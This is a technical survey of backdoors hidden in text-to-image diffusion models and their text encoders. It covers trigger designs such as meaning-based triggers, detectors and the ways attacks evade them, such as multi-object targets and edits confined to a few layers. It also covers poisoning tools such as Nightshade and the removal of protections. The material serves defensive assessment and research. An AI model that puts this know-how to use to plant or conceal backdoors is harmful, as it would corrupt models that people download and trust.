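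Another design splits the backdoor between two components. In *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024), the trigger makes an altered text encoder produce a special embedding, which activates a second backdoor in the diffusion model. Testing either component with a clean version of the other might never reveal the attacker's image. An assessor should therefore test the components in the combination that the product uses.

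### Triggers made of a meaning

All the triggers so far are a particular character, word or phrase, which a defender can search for. Researchers have since tried to remove that weakness. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) uses a sentence structure as the trigger. It trains the text encoder to respond to prompts that have the structure, and to behave normally on near-copies with words added, deleted or swapped.

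*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a prompt. The trigger combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The prompt "This kitty in the backyard suddenly chased after a tiny butterfly" activates the backdoor, and so does a version with emojis in place of the nouns.

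Like EvilEdit, their method, SemBD, changes the matrices for keys and values, but it does so by training them to map eleven sentences with the same meaning to the target's keys and values. Sentences with the same meaning already have similar embeddings, and Chen and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the difference between two sentences' cross-attention outputs is at most proportional to the distance between their embeddings. New wordings therefore tend to set off the backdoor too. In tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, the backdoor worked with all 100 test sentences, which were written by a language model and not used in training.

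Keeping the trigger narrow is difficult. Without an additional loss term, 78 percent of incomplete versions of the trigger also activated the backdoor in v1.5, and 81 percent did in SDXL. Chen and colleagues reduced these rates to 3 and 6 percent by adding fragments of the trigger sentences to the training and requiring the model to treat them as before. A more detailed test with whole sentences found higher rates. The backdoor fired 18 percent of the time in v1.5 and 30 percent in SDXL when the scene was missing, and 7 and 38 percent when the subject was missing. People can therefore activate this kind of trigger by accident, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to choose a scene that few people ask for.

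Images generated from clean prompts also changed somewhat. Their overall quality, measured by FID, was as good as before, but they differed more from the original model's images than EvilEdit's did. LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between two pictures, was 0.33, compared with 0.19 for EvilEdit.

The attacker needs to change the model's weights and distribute the altered model. The backdoor remained more than 90 percent effective after fine-tuning on clean pictures, whether the fine-tuning changed all the weights or only added LoRA layers.

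Chen and colleagues also ran seven attacks, including their own, in the same test, so the rates are easier to compare than those from separate papers. However, researchers proposing a new attack have little reason to tune the older ones. BadT2I's 53.6 percent is far below the results that Zhai and colleagues report for their pixel version, probably because the target was harder.

| Attack | Part changed | What the attacker needs | Success in the common test | After later fine-tuning |
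|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-encoder backdoor (Struppek and colleagues) | Text encoder | The encoder's weights and English text | 97.6% | Not tested |
| BadT2I (Zhai and colleagues) | U-Net | Control of training, captioned pictures | 53.6% | Patch survives 10,000 steps; objects and styles not tested |
| EvilEdit (Wang and colleagues) | Key and value matrices | The model's weights, no data | 100% | Up to 90% after 1,500 steps |
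| BadBlocks (Wu and colleagues) | A few layers of the U-Net | Control of fine-tuning, captioned pictures | Not included | Not reported |
| SemBD (Chen and colleagues) | Key and value matrices | The model's weights and eleven sentences | 100% | Above 90% |
| Sentence structure (*Trigger without Trace*) | Text encoder | The encoder's weights and generated text | 66.2% | Not included |

In the same test, the sentence-structure attack roughly doubled the FID on clean prompts, from 24.5 to 48.7. A victim would probably notice that something was wrong with such a model.

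### How realistic the threat is

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using a backdoored text-to-image model against real users. The closest report is from 2025, when Zeng's group announced that a language model on Hugging Face very probably contained a backdoor. The evidence was a detector's finding about one file, which doesn't show who planted the backdoor or whether anyone used it.

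The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety. A good backdoor doesn't affect pictures generated without the trigger, few people look for one, and a victim who gets a strange picture might blame the model's usual unreliability.

Attackers have ways to spread a tampered model. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found that people often obtained pretrained classifiers in ways that would let an attacker substitute another file, and sharing has grown since. By 2025 the most popular text encoder on Civitai had more than 100,000 downloads. As an example of how a false copy might spread, Wang and colleagues give the account name "runwaym1", which ends in the digit one and is easily mistaken for "runwayml", a publisher of Stable Diffusion. An edit can plant a trigger in a second. *STEDiff*, a paper from 2026, states that such attacks typically take substantial time and memory, which may be true of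 training a whole U-Net.

Getting the trigger into a user's prompt is a greater obstacle. Like a homoglyph, an invisible character matters mainly when users copy prompts or rely on a prompt tool. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing attacks for relying on unnatural, hard-to-read prompts. Users supply common words and meanings themselves, but triggers based on these are more likely to be discovered.

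The attacker also needs a motive, and shocking strangers at random brings little gain. More plausible goals are a hidden bias in pictures of a political group, advertising that appears with a common word, or errors in pictures that a competitor uses as training data. Zhai and colleagues also suggest that a harmless-looking prompt could make the model produce pornography. This could get past a check on the prompt, though a check on the finished picture might still catch it. Backdoors have legitimate uses too. An owner can plant one as a watermark to prove that a model is theirs, and Struppek and colleagues used backdoors to make an encoder ignore words for nudity, although related requests, such as one for a person taking a shower, could still lead to nude pictures.

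Which triggers matter depends on how a product uses its model. The greeting-card company writes its own prompts, so a stray Cyrillic letter is unlikely to reach the model unless an employee copies text from elsewhere. A trigger made of common words or a cheerful garden scene could be in those prompts from the first day. The clinic's staff also write their own prompts, but they may believe that training on their own photographs has removed any hidden trigger from the downloaded model. The results for BadT2I, EvilEdit and SemBD do not support that belief.

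## Checking a downloaded model for hidden triggers

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves many backdoors in place, so anyone who builds on a downloaded model has to look for them. It makes sense to start with the checks that take little effort and give definite answers. The assessor verifies where the files came from and compares the components with any trusted copies. Checks on users' prompts and the model's internal activity come next, but they give only probabilities. If the checks reveal a backdoor, the assessor has to decide whether to repair or discard the model.

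### Source, files and components

The assessor should download the model from the original publisher's account, record the exact version and compare the file's cryptographic hash with the published one. The published hash should come from a separate place, such as the developer's website, because someone who can replace a file on a sharing site can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature is stronger, since a forger would need the publisher's secret key. The assessor should also check the file format, because many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run code when the file is loaded. The newer safetensors format avoids this by holding only numbers and their descriptions.

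If a clean copy of the same model exists, the assessor can compare the weights directly. For each table of $n_i$ weights, the average difference is

$$d_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\left|\theta_{i,j}^{\text{clean}}-\theta_{i,j}^{\text{suspect}}\right|$$

Wu and colleagues used this measure on BadBlocks, their attack on a few layers of the U-Net, and found much smaller differences than after attacks on the whole network. They conclude that BadBlocks is harder to detect in the weights. This is true only if the assessor expects some difference, for instance because the supplier claims to have fine-tuned the model. If the file should be an exact copy, even a small difference is suspicious, provided both files use the same numerical precision.

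Even a fine-tuned model may have parts that should match the original. The first Stable Diffusion uses OpenAI's CLIP text encoder unchanged, so the assessor can compare a copy's encoder with the original. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because some people fine-tune the encoder as well. But the assessor can remove any backdoor in the altered encoder by loading the original, without knowing the trigger. This would stop the attack of Struppek and colleagues, but not EvilEdit, BadBlocks or SemBD, which alter the U-Net.

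A fine-tuned U-Net may differ from the original in almost all its weights, so comparing the two can't distinguish a backdoor from legitimate training. The other checks are mainly useful in this situation.

### Neural Cleanse and the missing list of labels

With a classifier, a defender can search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and others presented in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean network, it takes a large change to make every picture count as a speed limit sign, whereas in a backdoored one the attacker's small sticker is enough. For each label $y$, the method looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly to paste the pattern:

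$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}L\big(f((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the classifier labels every clean picture $x$ as $y$ once the pattern is pasted on. The second term penalizes large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. After one search per label, the method scores each mask by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. It flags any label whose mask is smaller than the median and scores above 2. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, with masks of 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66, 70 and 9 pixels. The last label scores 7.7, and none of the others exceeds 1.5. A backdoor that affects only one class, such as stop signs, may go undetected, because the search requires a change that works on every picture.

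The method doesn't transfer directly to a text-to-image model because it needs a list of possible targets, and a generator's target could be any picture. A small change to a prompt can also have the same effect on every picture without being a hidden trigger, as adding the word "watercolor" does.

Searching for the trigger instead of the target is also difficult. *T2IShield* points out that any token may carry the backdoor, and calls it infeasible to analyze each one. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, and one picture took 14 seconds on a consumer graphics card in the paper's tests. At that speed, one picture per token would take eight days, which is feasible for a determined assessor. But a trigger can also be a pair of tokens, such as "beautiful cat", and trying every pair would take more than a thousand years.

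Some detectors for diffusion models look for a trigger in the random noise from which generation starts, but a trigger in the prompt doesn't change that noise. Most detectors for text-to-image models therefore examine incoming prompts and flag any that seem to activate a backdoor, so they miss a backdoored model if nobody submits the trigger.

This limitation matters less for the greeting-card company, whose customers choose from a menu. Before release, the company can run every prompt the menu allows and compare the images with those a clean base model generates from the same seeds. Any trigger outside the menu does little harm because customers can't submit it. The clinic's staff can type any prompt, so the clinic has to keep checking the model while it is in use.

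### Scanning and rewriting prompts

The character check that catches homoglyphs would also catch BadT2I's zero-width space trigger if it covers invisible characters, but it can't detect triggers made of ordinary words.

Rewriting the prompt may break such a trigger. Chew (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, changed letters or replaced words with synonyms, so that "beautiful car" might become "beautiful automobile". This kept the trigger from taking over the cross-attention in all the attacks tested. *PEPPER* (2025), however, reports that backdoors resist simple synonym replacement but weaken in long, detailed prompts. Its method adds unobtrusive details and chooses a wording that is distant in meaning but should give a similar picture.

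According to *Trigger without Trace*, itself an attack paper, Chew's method greatly worsens ordinary pictures. Rewriting prompts also doesn't reveal the backdoor, so the operator may never learn that the model has one. It is poorly suited to stopping SemBD, the backdoor that responds to a prompt's meaning regardless of wording. PEPPER's larger changes might help, but a rewritten prompt that still produces a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden probably keeps much of the trigger.

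UFID detects backdoors by generating pictures from several variations of a prompt and measuring how similar each pair is, according to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). Pictures from an ordinary prompt change with the wording, while a backdoor tends to produce the same target each time, so very similar pictures suggest a backdoor. The operator needs only black-box access but has to generate several pictures per prompt.

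### Attention maps

T2IShield looks at cross-attention. For each token, the U-Net produces an attention map, a grid showing how strongly each region of the picture draws on that token. In an ordinary prompt, the maps for "boat" and "lake" highlight different regions. A trigger has to suppress the other words to impose its target, and their maps come to resemble its own. *T2IShield* calls this the assimilation phenomenon and measures it by

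$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar{M}\big\|_F$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$ averaged over the denoising steps, and $\bar{M}$ is the mean of the maps. A low $F$ means the maps are alike. The simple version of the detector flags a prompt if $F$ is below 2.5. Another version computes how the maps vary together and passes the result to a trained linear classifier.

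The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two attacks, the text-encoder backdoor of Struppek and colleagues and VillanDiffusion, which places its backdoor in LoRA layers. The simple version flagged about 96 to 98 percent of triggered prompts for both attacks. But on VillanDiffusion its precision, the share of flags that are correct, was only 66 percent. If that test had as many clean prompts as triggered ones, as the full test set did, the simple version flagged about half of the clean prompts. The trained version reduced this to about 23 percent.

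The trained version's detection rate depends on which attacks it was trained on. It detected 68 percent of the prompts that triggered the text-encoder backdoor when trained only on VillanDiffusion, and 86 percent when trained on both attacks.

After an alarm, T2IShield searches for the trigger by splitting the prompt in half and generating a picture from one half, then from the other if necessary. If a half produces a picture that closely resembles the full prompt's, T2IShield splits that half again, and repeats the process until one token is left. If neither half does, it dismisses the alarm as false. This works for a one-token trigger, but SemBD's trigger is spread over the whole sentence. Neither half would normally contain all of it, so T2IShield would probably dismiss a correct alarm.

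### Neuron activations and normal denoising

*Efficient Input-Level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents NaviT2I, a method that measures how much each token changes the activity of the network's neurons. Zhai also led the work on the BadT2I attack. Zhai and colleagues observed that trigger tokens tend to cause unusually large changes early in denoising. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the method therefore needs only the first denoising step and can stop a suspicious prompt before the model generates the full image.

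Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, start from clean prompts instead of known signs of a backdoor. At each step $t$, their method, NDDL, summarizes the attention maps, the partly denoised image and the predicted noise in a list of $d$ numbers, $r_t$. A small network learns from clean prompts to predict the next list, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$. The error of that prediction is

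$$E_t=\frac{1}{d}\left\|r_{t+1}-\hat{r}_{t+1}\right\|_2^2$$

The detector averages the error over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. It flags prompts that score above $\mu+m\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of clean prompts' scores and $m$ is a chosen multiple. Setting this threshold requires no examples of attacks.

On BadT2I, accuracy was 59 to 64 percent with any one of the three kinds of measurement and 99 percent with all three. The middle denoising steps were the most informative, so NDDL needs more denoising steps than NaviT2I to check a prompt.

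Li and colleagues also prove that if the predictor's error on normal steps is at most $\eta$ and the backdoor shifts a step by $\delta$, the error on that step is at least $\delta-\eta$. Comparing errors is therefore certain to separate triggered steps from normal ones only when $\delta$ is more than twice $\eta$. A backdoor that makes only small changes at each step might stay below that limit.

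The table compares the three methods. The false alarm rates for T2IShield are calculated from its published precision, assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

| Method | Models and attacks tested | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simple version | Stable Diffusion v1.4; text-encoder backdoor and VillanDiffusion | 98% and 96% | About 8% and 49% | 9 milliseconds, after generating the picture |
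| T2IShield, trained version | The same | 86% and 95% | About 3% and 23% | 12 milliseconds, after generating the picture |
| NaviT2I | U-Net models and diffusion transformers; eight attacks | Average AUC of 0.963, according to Papernotes | About 10% on a clean model, in a test by Chen and colleagues | 4 to 17% of the computation of earlier methods, according to Papernotes |
| NDDL | Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL; five attacks | Accuracy of 97 to 99% | Not reported separately | Runtime not reported |
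| NDDL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α | Accuracy of 91 to 92% | Not reported separately | Runtime not reported |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α are diffusion transformers, a newer design without a U-Net. NDDL's accuracy figures on Stable Diffusion v1.5 come from 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. Because the two sets are the same size, the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 6 percent when accuracy is 97 percent, and to 18 percent when it is 91 percent.

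It is also unclear what NDDL reacts to. In an ideal text-encoder backdoor, the U-Net receives exactly the embedding of the target text, so its activity is the same as for an ordinary request for that picture. NDDL nevertheless identified this attack with 98 percent accuracy. Either the altered encoder imitates the target imperfectly, or the detector responds to something unusual about the target. Running NDDL on ordinary requests for the target picture would show which explanation is right, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

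### Attacks the detectors were not built for

Chen and colleagues tested T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I on SemBD. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | SemBD prompts flagged | Prompts flagged on a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| UFID | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| T2IShield, simple version | 25.8% | 11.4% |
| T2IShield, trained version | 2.0% | 5.4% |

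Only the simple version of T2IShield flagged SemBD clearly more often than it flagged prompts on a clean model. Its detection rate for SemBD ranged from 12 to 36 percent across six runs of the attack with different random seeds.

SemBD also evades detection by using a target with several objects, such as an astronaut with a backpack riding a horse on Mars, which spreads the attention over different regions. When Chen and colleagues limited the target to one object, T2IShield's two versions flagged 100 and 98 percent of triggered prompts. If half the test prompts were clean, their accuracies of 80 and 88 percent imply that they also flagged about 39 and 22 percent of the clean ones. NaviT2I still found only 34 percent of triggered prompts. An attacker can therefore get past T2IShield by changing the target, while NaviT2I often misses the meaning-based trigger even when the target has one object.

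A high detection rate can also be misleading. In the same single-object test, NaviT2I flagged 77 percent of the prompts that triggered the sentence-structure backdoor from *Trigger without Trace*. But its accuracy was 46 percent, worse than guessing, which implies it also flagged about 84 percent of clean prompts. The attack damages the text encoder so badly that the detector may have been reacting to the general damage.

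An attacker can sometimes avoid detection by moving the backdoor to a different part of the model. In a test by Wu and colleagues, the simple version of T2IShield detected a text-triggered attack 94 to 97 percent of the time, but only 9 to 11 percent of the time when they confined the attack to the few layers that BadBlocks alters. T2IShield averages the attention maps over the whole U-Net, so normal maps from the unaltered layers hide the abnormal ones. Checking each layer separately might reveal the abnormal maps, but it could also cause more false alarms. Chew found no assimilation in backdoors planted through Textual Inversion, a method for teaching a model a new word.

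Li and colleagues didn't test NDDL on SemBD. NDDL may help against SemBD because it isn't limited to one known sign of a backdoor. But it learns what is normal from the suspect model itself, so if the trigger is a common scene that appears in the supposedly clean prompts, NDDL may learn the backdoor as normal behavior.

Published results conflict even for attacks that the detectors were built to catch. Li et al. and Chen et al. both tested Stable Diffusion v1.5 with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so guessing would score 50 percent.

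| Detector | Attack | Accuracy, Li and colleagues | Accuracy, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Text-encoder backdoor | 85.5% | 47.0% simple, 64.5% trained |
| T2IShield | EvilEdit | 85.3% | 55.5% simple, 54.0% trained |
| NaviT2I | Text-encoder backdoor | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| NaviT2I | EvilEdit | 94.8% | 54.3% |

The gaps more likely come from differences in triggers, targets and thresholds than from self-interest. Chen and colleagues would benefit if older attacks looked easy to detect, and Li and colleagues would benefit if rival detectors looked weak, but each group reported the opposite. Chen and colleagues' figures also contradict each other. They report that NaviT2I found 68.6 percent of prompts with the text-encoder trigger and was 88.3 percent accurate, but reaching that accuracy on a set split evenly between prompts with and without the trigger requires finding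 at least 76.6 percent of the triggered ones. An assessor should therefore test a detector on the model in question by planting a known backdoor in a clean copy and checking how often the detector finds it.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, 5 of which have a backdoor, with a detector that catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. It would flag 4 or 5 of the backdoored models and about 50 of the 995 clean ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged models would have a backdoor. There would also be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the roughly 946 models that pass has a backdoor.

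Discarding all the flagged models would be safe but would waste about 50 good ones. The company should apply a second check that relies on different evidence. If it had the same error rates as the detector and its errors were independent, both checks would flag about 4 backdoored models and 2 or 3 clean ones. Two detectors that both use attention maps would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second check should compare components or try to reproduce the backdoor. To reproduce it, the assessor generates pictures with and without the suspected trigger, from the same seeds, in both the suspect model and a clean one. If the trigger consistently produces unrelated content in the suspect model only, that is strong evidence of a backdoor.

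The example assumes one verdict per model, but the published rates are per prompt. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent per prompt, 100 clean prompts have a 99 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm, if the alarms are independent. The assessor should therefore compare the number of alarms with the number the same prompts set off in a clean model.

### Repairing or discarding the model

Once the assessor knows the trigger, concept editing can remove its effect. *T2IShield* tested two methods on 16 triggers, using each method to make the model treat the trigger like an empty prompt. Refact, which edits the text encoder, reduced the attack's success from 97 to 1 percent and raised the pictures' average similarity to normal ones from 0.52 to 0.85. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers, reduced success to 20 percent, but the similarity barely changed, at 0.53, because it blocked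 most of the targets without restoring normal pictures. UCE also failed completely on three triggers, including "coffee".

Refact's result applies only after the assessor has found the right trigger. The comparison pictures came from prompts without the trigger, so the test doesn't show whether a model repaired for "coffee" can still draw a cup of coffee.

Pruning, which removes part of a network's connections, doesn't require knowing the trigger. Chen and colleagues tried it on the SemBD backdoor in Stable Diffusion v1.5. The backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time after they pruned 30 percent of the network. Pruning half stopped it from working but raised FID from 23.8 to 47.5, indicating much worse images. Other researchers have tried unlearning, which trains the model to ignore a trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) cites two such methods from 2025 and a workshop paper titled "It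 is hard to unlearn dogged backdoor samples in diffusion models".

For most users, discarding the model is better than repairing it. The greeting-card company can download a clean base model, and the clinic can fine-tune one again on its own photographs. Repair is worth considering when nobody can repeat the supplier's training, for instance because the training pictures are lost. An assessor who removes one trigger still has to look for others, because a single text encoder can hold dozens.

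## Altered images that artists use against model training

A protective perturbation is a small change that the owner of a picture makes before publishing it, to hinder anyone who later trains a model on the picture or edits it without permission. In the gradient attack on classifiers, an outsider makes the change, and the resulting error harms the people who rely on the model.

Artists use Glaze to stop others from copying their style. PhotoGuard protects photographs, especially of people, against editing, and Anti-DreamBooth protects them against being used to personalize a model on someone's face. Nightshade corrupts what a large model learns about a whole concept, such as "dog", to give its developer a reason not to train on artists' work. A picture protected against one use may be open to the others, so a tool's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which use the tool is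 meant to prevent.

### Glaze and the shifted style

An imitator can download about 20 pictures by an illustrator and fine-tune Stable Diffusion on them. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, found that this took 18 minutes on average on a cheap graphics card. Glaze changes what the model learns from those pictures. It redraws the artwork $x$ in a clearly different style, which gives a target picture $x_{target}$, and then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the original:

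$$\min_{\delta}\;\|E(x+\delta)-E(x_{target})\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)\le p$$

Here $E$ is the image encoder of a public model, and $p$ limits the visible difference, measured by LPIPS. If the artwork is a charcoal portrait and the target is an oil painting, people still see charcoal in the altered image, but the encoder's output is close to its output for the oil painting. A model fine-tuned on enough of these altered images associates the artist's name with the wrong style.

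More than 1,100 people from the art community took part in the evaluation. Ninety-three percent of the artists rated the protection as successful, and 92 percent found the changes small enough to accept in their own work. In a follow-up survey of 151 participants, 87 percent still rated it as successful when an artist had altered only a quarter of their online pictures. These judges knew the subject well but weren't neutral, since 97 percent of the artists expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security.

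### PhotoGuard and Anti-DreamBooth

PhotoGuard, which Salman's group presented in 2023, protects a photograph against edits such as moving the people in a holiday snapshot to a prison. The simpler version solves much the same problem as Glaze, but with an unrelated picture, such as a plain gray one, as its target. The image editor's encoder then loses most of what was in the snapshot, and the edited picture looks unrealistic or has little to do with the original. Another version, which needs more computation, runs the editing process and adjusts the photograph to spoil the final output.

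Anti-DreamBooth is named after DreamBooth, the fine-tuning method that can teach a model one person's face from a few photographs. As Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, explain, it works against the denoiser instead of the encoder and makes the error in the predicted noise as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t(x+\delta),\,t,\,\tau(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le p$$

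This is the ordinary training loss for the altered photograph, whose noisy latent representation is $z_t(x+\delta)$. Fine-tuning has to reduce this artificially high loss, which interferes with learning the face. The designers wanted to prevent fake pictures of people, but Hönig and colleagues found that the tool also hinders copying an artist's style. They tested it alongside Glaze and Mist, another tool for artists that attacks the encoder.

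### Nightshade and the poisoned concept

Glaze has little effect on a large model trained on data from millions of sources, because one artist's pictures are a tiny part of the data. The same research group designed Nightshade for such models. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues assume that the artist can publish pictures with captions and download an open model, but has no access to the developer's training program.

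To make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs, the tool starts with real photographs of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs. It then generates typical pictures of cats with an open model and solves the Glaze problem with those cats as targets. A person checking the result sees a dog with a correct caption, but the encoder produces numbers close to those of a cat. A model trained on many such pairs learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats, without the secret trigger that a backdoor needs.

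The team first tried a cruder attack that gave pictures the wrong captions, such as captions about dogs on pictures of cats. They attacked 121 objects and styles in four models. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and the team trained each one further on 100,000 new captioned pictures.

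| Attack | Model | Poisoned images per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong captions | Trained from scratch | 500 | 77% |
| Wrong captions | Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 92% |
| Wrong captions | Three finished models | 750 | 85% |
| Wrong captions | Three finished models | 1,000 | Over 90% |
| Nightshade | All four | 50 | 70 to 80% |
| Nightshade | Trained from scratch | 200 | 96% |
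| Nightshade | Stable Diffusion 2 | 200 | 87% |
| Nightshade | SDXL | 200 | 91% |
| Nightshade | DeepFloyd | 200 | 90% |

A generated picture counted as a success when a CLIP classifier labeled it as something other than the requested concept. It didn't have to show the attacker's chosen substitute, so a mangled dog could also count. By this measure, the clean models already failed up to 8 percent of the time. Success rates were generally higher when human raters judged the pictures. In the last four rows, the artist prepared the pictures with the same model that the developer later trained. When the two models differed, attacks with 200 altered pictures still succeeded 72 to 90 percent of the time.

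The damage spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". With 100 altered pictures in SDXL's training data, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time for the poisoned concept, 76 percent for the most closely related concepts and 5 percent for distant ones. The 5 percent figure is within the error rate of clean models. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter.

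Many separate attacks can together damage the whole model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 pictures each, FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and pictures of unrelated subjects became visibly worse. But the experiment used 25,000 altered pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, a much larger share than artists could expect to reach in a data set of hundreds of millions of pictures.

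### Why a few images can be enough

Earlier poisoning attacks on classifiers often needed to control 5 to 20 percent of the training data. For a generator trained on 600 million pictures, even 1 percent would be 6 million. Nightshade needs far fewer altered pictures to attack a single concept, such as dogs, because most of the training pictures have nothing to do with dogs and hardly affect what the model learns about the word. The altered pictures compete only with clean pictures of dogs and closely related concepts.

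Nightshade also needs relatively few altered images to counteract real photographs of dogs, because its images all push the model towards the same typical cat. The real photographs differ in breed, background and lighting, and their captions mention other things too, so their effects on the model's weights partly cancel out.

In the model trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed for 90 percent success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2 percent of it. If $N$ is the size of the data set and $f$ the share of it related to the concept, the number needed is roughly

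$$n\approx 0.02\,f\,N$$

Shan and colleagues measured $f$ for a number of concepts in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures. Applying the 2 percent ratio to four of them gives these estimates:

| Concept | Share of the collection, with related concepts | Clean pictures | Altered pictures needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,640 |
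| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

For "dragon", 12,480 pictures are 2 percent of the related pictures but only 0.002 percent of the collection. A group of fantasy artists might publish that many. Poisoning "portrait" would take about 30 times as much work.

The result with 100 altered pictures came from further training of finished models on only 100,000 new pairs. If dragons are as common in those pairs as in LAION-Aesthetic, the new data contains about 104 clean pictures related to dragons, and 100 altered ones would make up nearly half of the dragon-related pictures in that round. A company that trained on 10 million new pairs would have about 10,400 clean ones, and the experiments don't show what effect 100 altered pictures would have among that many.

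The 2 percent ratio is a rough guide. The model trained from scratch had 2,260 related clean pictures for an average concept, so about 45 altered pictures should have given 90 percent success, but in the main experiment 50 gave 70 to 80 percent. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds in a collection 600 times larger.

Once a model has learned a wrong association, further training on clean data removes it only slowly. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures and then trained it on 200,000 clean image-caption pairs. The attack still succeeded 84 percent of the time.

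The Nightshade paper also tests whether a developer could filter out the altered pictures. A program that checks whether a picture fits its caption caught 89 percent of ordinary wrongly captioned pictures but only 47 percent of Nightshade's, and it also discarded 10 percent of the clean data. With 300 altered pictures per concept, about 159 would get past the filter, enough for the attack to work. Replacing every caption with one written by BLIP, an image-captioning model, hardly helped either. BLIP usually still captioned the altered dog pictures as dogs, so they stayed paired with the word "dog".

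### Tests that removed the protections

Hönig and colleagues tested the protections by acting as an imitator would. They assumed that every picture an artist had online was protected and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Before training, they treated the pictures with ordinary tools that add noise, clean up an image or enlarge it. They also tried a more complex method that requires access to the model's weights.

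In each comparison, five crowd workers chose between a picture made from protected art and one made from the same artist's unprotected art. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture made from protected art. At 50 percent, the protection makes no difference to the judges, and near 0 percent it works very well.

The best single method combined noise with an enlargement program, and its median success rate was above 40 percent against each of Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. The complex method wasn't clearly better. Even with no attempt to remove the protection, judges preferred the pictures made from Glaze-protected art 30 percent of the time, while the Glaze team's results imply at most 10 percent on this scale. The gap is probably due to Hönig and colleagues using a standard fine-tuning program with slightly different settings. An imitator could do the same without knowing that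 Glaze exists.

Their stronger claim, that the copies are on average indistinguishable from those made with unprotected art, relies partly on choosing the best of four methods after people had judged the results, which in itself raises the rate at which the copies win. If each method had an independent 40 percent chance of winning a comparison, at least one of the four would win 87 percent of the time. An imitator can also choose the best of four results, but so could an imitator with unprotected art, who was given only one attempt in this study. A rate of 50 percent can also mean that both pictures copied the style badly, as happened with some artists. The results for single methods don't involve this selection and are enough to show that the protections were weak.

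Most artists Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' limits, so most judgments came from people without artistic training. An expert might notice differences they missed. But if an artist's customers can't see them either, an imitation can still cost the artist sales.

LightShed is a program that finds and removes protections from pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on protected pictures. They could make as many of these as they needed because anyone can download the protection tools. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reconstruct only the added pattern. If the reconstructed pattern is complex enough, the program flags the picture and subtracts the pattern from it. This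 works because the protections leave more regular traces than one would expect from their variety.

In tests by Foerster and colleagues, LightShed detected 99.98 percent of pictures treated with Nightshade and wrongly flagged no clean ones. It performed far better than the filters in the Nightshade paper. Foerster's team reports that LightShed also works against Glaze and that one trained network can recognize several kinds of protection. On the project page, they say they want to help the artistic community build better tools, and they share the code only for research and on request.

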